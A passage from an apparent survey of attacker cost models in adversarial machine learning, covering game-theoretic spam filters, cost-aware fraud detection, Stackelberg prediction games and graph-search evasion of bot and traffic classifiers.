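In some cases, though, the attacker does best by attacking less often. Every defence considered makes a classifier less accurate on ordinary items. For one well-known image classifier, the hardened version gives more correct answers overall only if more than about 17% of the images are attacks. When the equilibrium is mixed, the attacker attacks just often enough to leave the defender indifferent between the ordinary classifier and the hardened one. A model of the least costly single attack leaves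 out this choice of how often to attack.

### Fraudsters with a budget and fraudsters who want a profit

Kireev and colleagues compared two kinds of attacker on financial data, measuring costs in dollars. They note that early spam research measured attacks by their cost, but most researchers switched to mathematical distances once attention moved to images. A distance makes little sense for a table of customers or transactions, because it gives no way to judge whether switching from an Android phone to an iPhone is a large change.

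Their *cost-bounded* attacker will make any change that gets through and costs no more than a fixed amount, ε. Their *utility-bounded* attacker requires a profit of at least τ from each attack:

> g(x′) − c(x, x′) ≥ τ

Here g(x′) is the gain. In most of their experiments the attacker can't alter the gain, so each item has its own spending limit, g(x) − τ. A fraudster who wants at least $10 profit will spend up to $190 to get a $200 transaction through, and up to $1,990 for a $2,000 one. The cost-bounded attacker would have the same limit for both.

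Neither attacker tries to minimise cost, but they often come close. Kireev and colleagues' search program repeatedly makes the change that shifts the classifier's score most per dollar. They compared the cost of its attacks with the true minimum for a set of card transactions. Across three types of classifier, the median attack cost the minimum and the average was 1.8 times the minimum, though a few attacks cost over 100 times as much. A more thorough search, which kept 100 candidates at each step instead of one, had the same success rate of about 45% with a $10 budget but was nearly six times less time-efficient. An attacker who has to pay for searching might reasonably accept the occasional expensive attack.

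The defences were tested with two large datasets, one of about 600,000 card transactions and the other of 300,000 home-loan applications.

For the card data, Kireev and colleagues assumed that a fraudster could fake a different device for $0.10, use a different email domain for $0.20 or get a different type of card for $20. For the loans, they assumed that changing the weekday of the application would cost $0.10 and a false university diploma would cost $1,000. They took some of these prices from darknet markets at the time and guessed others, and they describe the scenarios as hypothetical.

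They then trained classifiers on simulated attacks of one kind and tested them against both. Training against cost-bounded attackers was a poor defence against utility-bounded ones. On the card data it helped, but with an assumed budget of $30 the classifier lost so much accuracy that the defender would have done better to ignore every feature a fraudster could change. On the loan data it made little difference, and in some settings attackers earned more than before. Training against utility-bounded attackers helped against both kinds. In one case it cut attackers' success rate on the loan data by 40% without reducing accuracy, even though the training was designed to stop only attackers who wanted a profit of at least a million.

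A likely reason is that a single budget protects small and large loans equally, while an attacker seeking profit will spend more on a large one. The result shows what happens when a defender assumes the wrong objective, but not which objective real fraudsters have, since Kireev and colleagues simulated all the attacks.

They also ran a test in which the fraudster could raise the transaction amount. Undefended classifiers did about as badly as before. Training against utility-bounded attackers still helped, but stricter training no longer reliably gave more protection. This is a weak test of unequal value because each extra dollar in the transaction also cost the fraudster a dollar, so a larger transaction was never more profitable in itself. In the first example, by contrast, rewording B brought in 8 more for a cost of 2.

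The prices and success rates are now several years old, but researchers are still working on the problem. *CaFA* (2025) develops cost-aware attacks on neural networks that classify tabular data, and requires the altered entries to satisfy the database's constraints. *FraudBench* (2026) argues that existing benchmarks still don't fully show whether an attacker limited to realistic changes could evade a fraud detector. It also describes boosted decision trees, one of the three types of classifier that Kireev and colleagues attacked, as a strong baseline for this kind of data.

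### Counting lost value as a cost

A defender of the least-cost assumption has a reply to all this. If an attack brings in less than it could have, the shortfall is a cost like any other, so the full cost of an attack is:

> c(x, x′) + (largest available gain − expected gain from x′)

The largest available gain is the same whichever attack the attacker chooses. Minimising this total is therefore the same as maximising profit. In the first two examples, where the largest gain is 20, the costs become:

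| Attack | Cost of the change | Gain forgone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording A | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Rewording B | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Buying 4 units | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| Buying 8 units | 8 | 0 | 8 |

Rewording B and buying 8 units are now the least costly choices. The reply also has a basis in the literature, since Lowd and Meek's definition of cost already included lost effectiveness, and Hardt and colleagues chose costs that roughly reflected lost revenue.

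But the reply changes what the assumption means. The condition that the attack must get through becomes unnecessary, because a blocked attack already counts as forgoing the whole gain. "The attacker minimises cost" then means the same as "the attacker maximises profit". The assumption also becomes hard to refute unless somebody measures the gains separately. A modeller can call any email a spammer sends the least costly by supposing that the alternatives would have brought in fewer sales.

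The reply also doesn't help models that measure cost as a distance. If rewording A changes four words and B changes six, A still has the lower cost when cost is a count of changed words. The email with the lowest count is the most profitable only in special cases, such as when all the emails that pass sell equally well and every change costs the same. Lowd and Meek's experiments used a count like this, and Brückner and Scheffer used a squared distance. Neither one measures how many sales a particular rewording would lose.

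Even a correct measure of forgone profit may not predict what the attacker does. In Dritsoula and colleagues' example, an attacker who makes 23 accesses gives up 77 of the possible reward. One who makes all 100 gives up nothing but has a 77 in 120 chance of losing 120, an average loss of 77. All 78 options from 23 to 100 accesses have the same total cost, so minimizing cost doesn't determine how often the attacker will choose each one. Those frequencies depend on the defender's payoffs and on how ordinary users behave.

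A defender who only wants to make attacks unprofitable needs less information. Kireev and colleagues note that a lower bound on the attacker's costs is enough, since a system that withstands an attacker with those costs will also withstand one with higher costs. If every change that gets through costs more than the attacker could gain from it, no attack is profitable, and the defender doesn't have to predict which one the attacker would pick. The defender still needs an upper limit on the gain, which a distance between two emails doesn't provide.

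## What convex costs make possible

A defender who wants to predict attacks, not just make them unprofitable, has to work out the attacker's best response to every defence it might install. For some convex cost functions, a formula gives that response.

### A formula for the attacker's response

Suppose a search engine ranks websites by a score, β·x = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂. The features x₁ and x₂ describe a site, say by the number of links to it and the length of its text, and β₁ and β₂ are the weights the search engine gives them. The owner of a site gains 1 for each point of score. Altering the site from x to x′ costs:

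> ½(x′ − x)ᵀC(x′ − x)

C is a matrix, a square table of numbers, that determines the cost of changing the features. If its only non-zero entries are C₁ and C₂ on the diagonal, changing the features by d₁ and d₂ costs ½C₁d₁² + ½C₂d₂². With non-zero entries off the diagonal, changing one feature can raise or lower the cost of changing the other.

The owner should keep changing a feature until the next small change costs as much as it brings in. For the first feature, a small change brings in β₁ per unit and costs C₁d₁ per unit, so the owner stops at d₁ = β₁/C₁. For all the features at once, the rule is:

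> x′ − x = C⁻¹β

If β = (2, 1) and C is diagonal with entries 4 and 1, the owner moves by (0.5, 1). This adds 2 points to the score and costs 1, for a profit of 1.

The search engine can substitute this response into its own optimization problem before choosing the weights. A site's final score is β·x + βᵀC⁻¹β, where the second term is the inflation from the owner's changes, which is 2 in the example. Doubling both weights doubles the owner's changes and quadruples the inflation, to 8. A weight on the first feature causes a quarter as much inflation as the same weight on the second, because the first costs four times as much to change.

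The starting point x doesn't appear in the formula, so every owner makes the same move, including the owner of a site that is already at the top. This odd result follows from the assumption that each extra point is worth as much as the last.

### Why a yes-or-no decision breaks the formula

A spammer gains nothing from an email that comes closer to passing the filter but is still blocked, so whatever success is worth, the spammer either changes the email enough to pass or leaves it alone. Suppose the email is at distance 3 from the nearest one that passes, and moving it a distance d costs ½d². Getting through then costs 4.5, so the spammer moves the email the whole distance if success is worth 5 and doesn't move it at all if success is worth 4.

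The same jump occurs when the provider adjusts the filter. With success worth 5, the spammer will cover any distance up to about 3.16. If the provider moves the boundary and the distance grows from 3 to 3.2, the cost rises to 5.12 and the spammer gives up. Where many spammers are at about the same distance, a slight change to the filter alters what all of them do. A provider who searches for the best filter in small steps can easily miss it.

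The cost ½d² is convex. The jump comes from the gain, which is zero up to the boundary and 5 beyond it, so a convex cost isn't enough to make the game smooth.

The usual remedy is to change the gain. Brückner and colleagues start from a sender who loses 1 whenever the filter blocks an email and nothing otherwise. That loss is neither smooth nor convex, so they replace it with the logistic loss, log(1 + eˢ), which falls gradually as the email's spam score s falls. The sender now benefits a little from lowering the score further once the email gets through, and will lower it somewhat even if the email is still blocked. This change makes the model easier to solve but slightly alters the attacker's goal.

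### When there is exactly one equilibrium

Brückner and colleagues study the game in which the email provider and the sender move at the same time. The single "sender" represents everyone who sends email, honest or not. Each player minimises its losses from the filter's classifications plus a penalty. The provider's penalty is ρ₋ times a measure of the size of the filter's weights, which discourages heavy reliance on a few words. The sender's penalty is ρ₊ times the transformation cost, which is again half the average squared distance.

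Three conditions guarantee at least one Nash equilibrium.

| Condition | What it does in the proof |
|---|---|
| Both losses are convex and smooth functions of the filter's score | Neither side's total cost has a false low point or a jump |
| Both penalties are smooth and curve upwards by at least some fixed amount everywhere | Each side has a single best response, which shifts gradually as the other side moves |
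| Each side's options form a convex, bounded set that includes its edges | The best response exists, and a standard theorem then supplies an equilibrium |

Proving that the equilibrium is unique requires more than convex costs. The proof uses a matrix that describes how each side's marginal costs change when either side makes a small move. If this matrix is *positive definite*, which roughly means that each side's marginal costs respond more to its own moves than to the other side's, there can be only one equilibrium. Brückner and colleagues split the matrix into three parts and need one further condition for each.

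| Further condition | What it does in the proof |
|---|---|
| The two losses have the same curvature at every score | Makes the part that contains the curvatures symmetric, so that it can't pull the total below zero |
| ρ₋ × ρ₊ exceeds a bound set by how steep the losses are | Lets the penalties outweigh the two sides' reactions to each other, which makes the total strictly positive |
| Both sides attach the same importance to each email, or the cost of changing one email doesn't depend on changes to the others | Stops the rest of the penalties from pulling the total below zero |

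The 2009 proof showed that two matrices each had only eigenvalues with positive real parts (an eigenvalue is a factor by which a matrix stretches some direction). The error was to conclude that their sum did too, which does not follow. For example, the matrices with rows (1, 10), (0, 1) and (1, 0), (10, 1) both have 1 as their only eigenvalue, but their sum has eigenvalues 12 and −8.

For logistic losses with every email weighted equally, the bound is ρ₋ × ρ₊ ≥ 1. If changing emails becomes half as costly for the sender, the provider must double its own penalty to keep the guarantee. The bound is conservative. When Brückner and colleagues ran their algorithms repeatedly from random starting points, they reached the same equilibrium even when the bound was violated by a factor of four. With larger violations, some runs failed to converge or began to approach different equilibria.

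### The email experiments

Brückner and colleagues tested the resulting filters on four collections of email from 1999 to 2010, each with about 75,000 to 170,000 messages. They measured performance with the F-measure, which combines the share of blocked emails that are spam with the share of spam that the filter blocks, and equals 1 for a perfect filter.

One experiment used a simulated sender because it was uncertain whether real spammers play a Nash equilibrium. These results are for logistic regression, a standard method for building a filter, on email from a commercial provider.

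| Filter | Sender changes nothing | Sender plays the equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logistic regression | 0.957 | 0.912 |
| Equilibrium version | 0.924 | 0.925 |

The equilibrium filter loses about three points when nobody attacks and gains about one when the sender behaves as the model assumes. It loses less on the other three collections.

The other main experiment used real changes in spam. Brückner and colleagues trained filters on old emails from four collections and tested them on 20 successive batches of later emails from each, giving 80 comparisons between any two methods. The equilibrium version of logistic regression was significantly better than the ordinary version in 59 comparisons and significantly worse in 5. For support vector machines, another standard method, the equilibrium version was significantly better in 65 and significantly worse in 2. It also beat a filter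 designed for the worst case, in which the sender may delete any 25 words, by 57 to 3.

These spammers were real, so the result is better evidence than the table above, but we can still infer little from it about their costs. Spam changes over the years for many reasons, and a filter that spreads its weight over many words may perform better whatever the reason. The advantage also shrank as the training sets grew, and it was slight on a collection that spanned only a few months. Brückner and colleagues tried to estimate ρ₊, the weight of the sender's transformation cost, from the most recent training emails, but it had almost no effect on performance on those emails. They therefore fixed it at values that had generally worked well. If very different values of ρ₊ fit the emails about equally well, we can't infer from the emails how costly the changes were.

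### When the provider commits first

In 2011, Brückner and Scheffer turned the prediction game into a Stackelberg game with the provider as leader. The provider's problem then contains the sender's problem, which generally makes it hard to solve even if both sides' losses are convex. *Optimal Learning from Verified Training Data* (Bishop, Tran-Thanh and Gerding, 2020) notes that standard methods can find a local optimum, a choice that no small adjustment improves, but can't guarantee that it is close to the best one.

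They found a special case that can be solved completely. It has squared losses and a squared-distance cost. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss*, illustrate this kind of game with health insurance. An insurer predicts a policyholder's costs as w·x, where x is what the policyholder reports and w is a list of weights. The policyholder would like the prediction to be z, and solves:

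> choose x′ to minimise (w·x′ − z)² + γ × |x′ − x|²

A larger γ makes misreporting more costly. The solution again fits in a formula. After the misreporting, the insurer's prediction is:

> (w·x + αz) / (1 + α), where α = |w|²/γ

This is a weighted average of the honest prediction and the one the policyholder wants. If the honest prediction is 10, the policyholder wants 4 and α is 1, the insurer predicts 7. If misreporting becomes four times as costly, α falls to 0.25 and the prediction is 8.8.

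The insurer can substitute this expression into its own problem and choose w so that the distorted predictions are close to the truth. This removes one level of optimisation, but w now also appears in the denominator, through α, and the problem isn't convex. Bishop and colleagues solved it using dozens of *semidefinite programs*, a kind of convex problem in which the unknowns must keep a matrix from having negative eigenvalues. *Fast Algorithms for Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reduced this to a single program. It also gave a simpler convex form that could be solved over 20,000 times faster than with the original method.

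The 2022 paper removed the fraction with a change of variables. Let

> a = (α − 1)/(α + 1) and v = 2w / (√γ(1 + α))

The distorted prediction then becomes ½z + ½az + ½√γ(v·x), which is linear in the unknowns a and v. They must satisfy one constraint, |v|² + a² = 1, which puts them on the surface of a sphere. The insurer now has an ordinary least-squares problem, the kind used to fit a straight line to data, with the unknowns restricted to that sphere. A sphere's surface isn't convex, but mathematicians already had reliable methods for finding the true minimum of this kind of problem. For a fixed accuracy, the running time grows roughly in proportion to the number of non-zero entries in the data.

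Wei, Xu and colleagues (2026) keep the spherical constraint but find the solution faster in *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality*. Their algorithm alternates between solving the problem without the constraint and moving the answer back onto the sphere. They timed it on artificial data with 30,000 features, almost all of which are zero for any one example.

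| Method | 15,000 examples | 90,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Convex form from 2021 | 342 seconds | 490 seconds |
| Earlier iterative method on the sphere | 1.3 seconds | 2.8 seconds |
| Wei and colleagues | 0.7 seconds | 9.0 seconds |

A problem that is intractable in general now takes seconds on a laptop. The speed depends on the exact form of the game, though, and Wei and colleagues leave other losses and non-linear predictors for future work. The insurer must also know the target z for each example in its training data. And squared loss penalises a miss in either direction, so this attacker will make an effort to avoid overshooting the target. That may suit a policyholder who would be suspicious of an absurdly low premium, but a spammer has no reason to avoid a score that makes an email look more innocent than the target.

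### Which distances make a cheap disguise easy to find

Convexity helps the attacker too. Lowd and Meek had shown that a spammer can get close to the minimal adversarial cost of a linear filter by sending test emails. Nelson and colleagues extend this to "convex-inducing" filters, for which either the blocked emails or the passing ones form a convex set. They assume that features are quantities the attacker can vary freely, and they measure cost by a weighted ℓp distance from the attacker's ideal email:

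> (c₁|x′₁ − x₁|ᵖ + c₂|x′₂ − x₂|ᵖ + …)^(1/p)

With p = 1, the cost is the sum of the changes, each multiplied by its own weight. With p = 2, it is the straight-line distance with some features rescaled. As p grows, the cost depends increasingly on the largest single change.

When p = 1 and the blocked emails form a convex set, the attacker can find out whether any email with a cost of at most B would pass by testing only two emails per feature. One raises the feature by as much as B allows, and the other lowers it by as much, with all other features unchanged. If the filter blocks all of these emails, it must also block every mixture of them, because the blocked set is convex. With p = 1, the mixtures are exactly the emails that cost B or less, so the minimum cost of a passing email is above B. If one of the test emails passes, the minimum is at most B. Either result narrows the range, and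 the attacker can repeat the test with a new budget.

This takes few tests. With 100 features, each round needs at most 200 tests. An attacker who initially knows the minimum to within a factor of 1,000 can get within 10% of it in seven rounds, or at most 1,400 tests. The attacker never learns the rest of the filter's boundary. The number of tests needed to reconstruct a general convex boundary grows exponentially with the number of features.

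The same tests work less well with p = 2. In two dimensions, the emails that cost at most B fill a circle, but mixtures of the four test emails fill only the diamond inside it. A passing email could lie between the two. With 100 equally costly features, the mixtures rule out all emails only up to a cost of a tenth of B. The number of tests needed to narrow that gap to any fixed percentage grows exponentially with the number of features. With p below 1, the region curves inwards and fits inside the diamond, so the original tests are enough.

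The pattern reverses if the passing emails form the convex set. The attacker then has to find the lowest cost within a convex region. When p is at least 1, the cost is also convex, and known search methods can get close to the minimum with a manageable number of tests. When p is below 1, the cost isn't convex, and such a search can get stuck at a point that isn't the minimum.

| | p below 1 | p = 1 | p above 1 |
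|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked emails form a convex set | Few tests | Few tests | Exponentially many tests for a close answer |
| Passing emails form a convex set | Convexity no longer helps | Few tests | Few tests |

Only p = 1 is easy in both cases, which is the result that Nelson and colleagues emphasise.

### Other useful structures

Some models get their simplicity from a different property of the cost. Hardt and colleagues use *separable* costs, which in their simplest form are:

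> c(x, x′) = max(0, v(x′) − v(x))

Here v assigns each set of features a single number, and the cost of changing features is the amount by which v rises, or zero if it doesn't rise. Suppose acceptance is worth 2 and the lowest v among accepted sets of features is 10. Then everyone whose v is above 8 can get accepted at a cost below 2, and nobody below 8 will try. However complicated the classifier is, it admits everyone above some value of v. The defender therefore only needs to choose the best threshold on v, which makes the problem easy.

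Separable costs needn't be convex, because the function v can have any shape. But ordinary distances aren't separable, because a separable cost is zero for any change that leaves v the same or lowers it. Hardt and colleagues prove that, for costs in general, finding even an approximately optimal classifier is NP-hard.

In *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences*, Dong, Roth and colleagues (2018) return to attackers who gain in proportion to their score. Their defender doesn't know anyone's costs or original features and sees only the altered features, one person at a time. The cost must be convex, depend only on the change x′ − x, and grow as a fixed power, greater than one, of the size of that change, as the quadratic cost does.

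These conditions make the defender's problem convex as well. Suppose a filter scores emails for innocence using one feature, with weight β, and a certain spam email has the value −3 on that feature. If changing the feature by d costs ½d², the spammer raises it by β, and the email's final innocence score is −3β + β². For weights of 0, 1, 2 and 3, the score is 0, −2, −2 and 0. It is lowest at a weight of 1.5. Above that, adding weight helps the filter less than the spammer's larger response hurts it. The score has no other local minimum, so the defender can approach the best weights by trying slightly different ones and seeing how they do. If honest people also change their features in response to the filter, the defender's problem may no longer be convex.

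*A Game-Theoretic Approach to Adversarial Linear Support Vector Classification* (Farokhi, 2019) takes a similar approach to an attacker with a limited budget. Damage is the share of spam that gets through, and the budget limits the average squared change. The provider blocks as much spam as it can while keeping the amount of legitimate email it blocks within a limit. If the features of each class follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution and the attacker can make only linear changes plus random noise, each side can find its best response by solving a convex problem. Farokhi looks for an equilibrium by computing the two sides' best responses in turn.

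### Blocking roads

The least-cost assumption also simplifies games that don't involve classifiers. *Shortest-Path Network Interdiction* (Israeli and Wood, 2002) models an opponent who crosses a network by the shortest route and a planner who can lengthen or block a limited number of links.

Suppose a smuggler wants to drive from S to T. The route through A takes 2 hours to A and 4 more to T, and the route through B takes 3 hours to B and 5 more to T. The police have two checkpoints, each of which adds 4 hours to one stretch of road. With no checkpoints, the smuggler goes through A and takes 6 hours. If the police put both checkpoints on the route through A, the smuggler goes through B and takes 8 hours. If they put one on each route, the smuggler goes through A, which now takes 10 hours, compared with 12 through B.

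The police want to maximise the smuggler's minimum travel time. With thousands of roads, they can't list every route for every placement of the checkpoints. But finding the shortest route is a linear program, and every linear program has a *dual*, a second problem that turns a minimum into a maximum with the same value. Here the dual is to find how far apart S and T can be pulled on a map made of string, where each stretch of road is a piece as long as its travel time and the pieces are knotted together at the junctions. S and T stop when the strings along the shortest route are taut, so the greatest distance between them equals the shortest travel time.

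The police can therefore choose the checkpoints and pull the strings in a single maximisation. Each checkpoint must still be either placed or not, which makes large cases hard, but standard software can solve the combined problem, and Israeli and Wood also develop faster methods for it.

The substitution works because the smuggler minimises the same quantity that the police want to maximise. A smuggler who takes a slower route does the police no harm, so the police are still guaranteed at least 10 hours even if real smugglers don't optimise. A spam filter offers no such guarantee when the provider's losses and the spammer's costs are different quantities.

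### Realism and convenience

Few of these assumptions come with an argument about real attackers. The weighted sum of changes (p = 1) is the best defended. Nelson and colleagues consider it a natural measure of how much a spammer has edited an email, and the weights can assign a much higher cost to removing some features, such as the link to the seller's website. They are less confident in assuming that the attacker can test any combination of features. They say this may not be possible in every real setting, but assuming it lets them study the worst case.

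Brückner and colleagues describe the conditions for existence as mostly technical, and say that ordinary machine learning methods already meet the requirements on losses and penalties. They call the requirement of equal curvature "a crucial restriction". They show how to choose losses that satisfy it, but don't claim that real senders and providers have such losses. They find the link between the two penalties intuitive, since a provider should be cautious about large weights when its training emails are a poor guide to future ones. They use the squared distance as an approximation of the sender's costs. A field experiment in Kenya has since estimated quadratic costs from people's behaviour, though it did not study spammers.

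Farokhi limits the attacker to linear changes because this matches the attacker's abilities to those of a linear classifier and simplifies the analysis. The first reason is more a choice about fairness between the players than a fact about attackers. He adds that an attacker without this limit could do at least as much damage.

The models with convex sets of options also let the sender change every feature by any fraction, but an email either contains a word or doesn't. Brückner and colleagues acknowledge that this may be a limitation. They expect a filter built on the assumption that the sender can add half a word to be more defensive than it should be, though less so than one built for the worst case. Li and Vorobeychik consider the limitation too severe because spam and malware filters so often rely on yes-or-no features.

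## Costs and payoffs that are not convex

A model that lets a spammer add half a word may predict the wrong attack. In the earlier naive Bayes example, the spammer had to take 6 points off an email's score. Adding "meeting" removed 4 points at a cost of 2, and misspelling the product's name removed 6 at a cost of 4. If the spammer could make a fraction of a change, the least costly disguise would be to add "meeting" and make a third of the misspelling, at a cost of about 3.33. A real spammer can only make whole changes, so they would leave out "meeting" and just misspell the name, at a cost of 4.

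Convexity can also fail when the spammer has many intermediate options, for example because some words can replace others. Say an email mentions "the elixir" ten times. Changing every mention to "the tonic" costs the spammer 1, but changing only five costs 4, because readers think the email is about two products. If the cost were convex, changing five would cost at most 0.5, halfway between 0 for no changes and 1 for all ten.

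A *fixed cost* has the same effect. The attacker pays it once to make an attack possible at all, however often they then use it. Let F be the fixed cost and k the further cost of each use:

> C(0) = 0
>
> C(n) = F + kn for n above 0

If this cost were convex, n/2 uses could not cost more than the average of 0 uses and n uses. But they do:

> C(n/2) = F + kn/2
>
> average of C(0) and C(n) = F/2 + kn/2

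The difference is F/2, so any fixed cost, however small, breaks convexity.

The average cost per use is F/n + k, which falls as n grows. Suppose rewording an email by hand costs 5, while a rewriting program costs 900 to develop and 0.50 per email to run.

| Emails | 1 | 50 | 200 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand: total cost | 5 | 250 | 1,000 | 50,000 |
| Program: total cost | 900.50 | 925 | 1,000 | 5,900 |
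| Program: average cost per email | 900.50 | 18.50 | 5 | 0.59 |

An attacker who wants to get one email through minimises cost by rewording it by hand, while a *mass attacker*, who aims at very many interchangeable targets, does so by writing a program to reword them. A cost function c(x, x′) that covers a single email can't distinguish between these attackers because it leaves out the number of emails, n. Attacks that exploit a software flaw are similar, since much of the work comes before the first use.

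The fourth failure comes from the shape of the payoff. Suppose a hotel can buy up to 100 fake reviews, and n of them bring in n²/10, because most of the benefit comes from getting near the top of the rankings. If a review costs 6, buying 50 loses 50 and buying 100 makes 400. The net payoff is convex in n, so it is always highest at one end of the range, and the hotel should buy 100 reviews if the price is below 10 and none if it is above. A website that makes fake reviews harder to get might therefore raise their price from 6 to 9 without reducing purchases, but stop them entirely by raising it to 11.

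### The cost of a synonym

A count of changed words overstates the cost of using a synonym. To correct this, Li and Vorobeychik, in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification* (2014), put words that can replace each other into the same class. Their cost function is:

> c(x, x′) = sum over words i of the smallest aᵢ|x′ⱼ − xᵢ|, where j is any word in i's class that has changed

Here xᵢ is 1 if the original email contains word i and 0 if it doesn't, x′ⱼ is defined the same way for word j in the altered email, and aᵢ is the importance of word i to the spammer. The cost depends on whether another word in the class now serves the purpose that word i served. These are the costs when a class contains only "money" and "cash", each with importance 1, and the original email contains only "money".

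| Change | Distance | Cost with substitution |
|---|---|---|
| Replace "money" with "cash" | 2 | 0 |
| Delete "money" | 1 | 1 |
| Add "cash" and keep "money" | 1 | 1 |

It is reasonable to treat swaps between close synonyms as free. But Li and Vorobeychik also group words that differ by a letter or two, so replacing "clearance" with "claerance" is free too, although the misspelling may put some buyers off. Taking the smallest of several costs also tends to destroy convexity, because each alternative can create its own local minimum.

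Li and Vorobeychik simulated attacks on four kinds of classifier with three datasets: emails from the energy company Enron, the Ling-Spam collection and a set of internet advertisements. The Enron classifiers were trained on 3,172 emails and tested on 2,000 others, half of them spam. Builders of filters usually leave out words that add little accuracy, to avoid fitting chance patterns in the training data. Li and Vorobeychik found that this helps attackers. If the filter counts "money" and ignores "cash", the spammer can write "cash" instead. With attackers present, the filters generally needed more words to reach their lowest error rate. The attacks did more damage when the spammer could use substitutes, and more still when each word had more substitutes.

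A simple remedy is to have the filter treat each class as one feature, so that "money" and "cash" count the same. This filter often did better on the Enron emails than the filters Brückner and Scheffer derived from their Stackelberg game, but it did relatively poorly on Ling-Spam.

### The whole game as one program

Li and Vorobeychik's main method solves the Stackelberg game without assuming anything about the shape of the cost. They turn the game, a *bi-level* problem with the attackers' problems inside the provider's, into a single *mixed-integer linear program*, in which some unknowns can be any number and others must be 0 or 1:

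1. List the altered emails that attackers could send. Work out what each one would cost each attacker, and whether that is within the attacker's budget.
2. Give each listed email a variable r, which is 1 if the filter passes it and 0 if not. This depends on the filter's weights, which are also unknowns.
3. For each attacker, give every listed email another variable, which is 1 for the email the attacker picks and 0 for the rest.
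4. Require each attacker's pick to be the cheapest email that passes. If even that is over budget, the attacker sends the original.
5. Choose the weights that minimise the filter's errors on legitimate emails and on what the attackers send, plus a penalty for large weights.

The fourth step uses a standard trick. For each alternative on the list, the program requires:

> cost of the pick ≤ cost of the alternative + M(1 − r)

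M is a very large number. Suppose the pick costs 4 and an alternative costs 2. If the filter passes the alternative, r is 1 and the requirement becomes 4 ≤ 2, which rules out the pick. If the filter blocks the alternative, M makes the right-hand side so large that the requirement has no effect. The program uses the costs only as a table of numbers, so they need not come from a convex function.

The full list is far too long to use, so Li and Vorobeychik sort the spam into 100 groups and treat each group as one attacker. They also start with a short list of emails, solve the program, work out each attacker's response to the resulting filter, and add any new emails to the list. They repeat this until there are no new emails to add.

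The resulting filter had lower error rates than the alternatives on all three datasets, and 80 to 100 groups were enough for nearly the best result. The simulated attackers used an extension of Lowd and Meek's search, which the method also uses to find new emails for its list. That search only approximates the least costly disguise, so the list may lack the email that a better attacker would send. The method is also slow. In their 2018 paper, Li and Vorobeychik report that it can handle only dozens of features, whereas filters may use thousands of words.

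### Retraining on the attacker's response

Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016) avoid the large program in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*. Their method needs only a routine that takes a filter and a spam email and returns the email the attacker would send instead. The provider trains a filter, runs the routine on every spam email, adds the returned emails to the training data labeled as spam, and trains again. If the filter blocks "pills", the routine might return an email with "p1lls", and then one with "tablets" once the filter blocks "p1lls" too. The process ends when a round produces no new emails, which usually took between 5 and 20 rounds.

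When retraining ends, the training data include the attacker's response to the final filter for every spam email. The filter's total loss on those data is therefore an upper bound on its loss against the attacker, and training lowers that bound. The bound may be well above the true loss, since the data also include responses to earlier filters that no attacker would send now. The proof requires the provider to keep every added email at full weight.

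Li and colleagues point out three weaknesses. Finding the attacker's best response is NP-hard in many models. If the routine only approximates that response, real attackers may find a better attack, and the upper bound no longer holds. The proof also assumes a single best response. Their own routine changes one randomly chosen feature at a time to improve the attacker's payoff. It can stop short of the best response, so they run it from several random starting points. In their tests, a few restarts were nearly always enough.

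On Enron emails with 30 yes-or-no features, retraining did nearly as well as the mixed-integer program and was much faster. Li and colleagues then tested retraining on 2,000 word frequencies from the Enron emails and on 784-pixel images of handwritten digits from MNIST. Ordinary classifiers did badly when the attacker's cost of making changes was low, while retrained ones did about equally well at every cost level. Retraining never made a classifier significantly worse in the absence of an attack.

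These tests are better evidence that the method works with many features than that it works with non-convex costs. The main results use a convex cost that grows exponentially with distance, although Li and colleagues say that other cost functions gave similar results. They also replaced the routine with a model of how people behaved in an experiment on evading filters. Retraining still made the filter more robust, even though that model doesn't optimise anything.

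### The cheapest path through a graph

Another approach is to specify which changes the attacker can make. *Evading Classifiers in Discrete Domains with Provable Optimality Guarantees* (Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues, 2018) represents these options as a *transformation graph*. Each point is a version of the attacker's item, and each arrow is a permitted change with a cost, so impossible changes have no arrow. The least costly attack is the path with the lowest total cost from the original to any version that gets past the classifier.

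Searching every path would often take too long. A* search, a standard route-finding method, adds an estimate of the remaining cost to the cost so far and explores the version with the lowest total first. It is certain to find the least costly path if the estimate is never too high. Kulynych and colleagues get their estimate from an unrealistic model in which the attacker can change every feature by any amount. For a linear classifier, a formula then gives the distance to the boundary. Removing restrictions can't raise the cost of the least costly attack, so the estimate is never too high.

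They tested this on a program that detects automated Twitter accounts from features such as the number of replies and the age of the account. The data covered 1,289 accounts from April 2016, each with under 1,000 followers. The classifier was 88% accurate, and the attacker tried to disguise the 41 test accounts it had labelled as bots. An average of 2.2 changes was enough for an account to pass as human, or 3.9 for the classifier to label it human with at least 75% confidence. A change meant moving a number into the next of 20 ranges, or adding or removing an app.

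They then replaced the count of changes with prices. At the time, online services charged about $2 to write a tweet or reply and $0.025 for a like or retweet. The attacker could buy these but could not delete anything or change any other feature.

| Attacker's aim | Accounts that could be disguised | Lowest cost | Average cost | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get past the classifier | 70% | $0.02 | $35.70 | $281.60 |
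| Look human with 75% confidence | 19% | $3.80 | $57.60 | $218.20 |

The highest cost is lower in the second row because fewer accounts could be disguised. The costs are slight underestimates, because each change's cost was calculated using the lowest value in the new range. They also apply only to this classifier. When Kulynych and colleagues tried the disguises from the earlier test on four other classifiers, between 38% and 74% of the least costly disguises still worked, compared with at least 84% of the high-confidence ones.

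The method can also help people who want to avoid surveillance. In a second test, the classifier predicted from encrypted traffic whether somebody was visiting a website on a watch list, and the user could fool it by sending dummy packets. A simple search that kept only the best version at each step succeeded for all 577 visits tested, adding an average of 12 packets. Some existing defences added up to 3,000. The search doesn't guarantee the minimum, so fewer packets may be enough.

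A graph can include a fixed cost. One arrow could stand for buying a rewriting program and lead to a second copy of the graph, where every change costs less. But the path would still show how the attacker disguises a single item, and the program's full price would be counted against that item. To represent a campaign, the modeller would have to put all its targets in the same graph.

### Changing the features and changing the object

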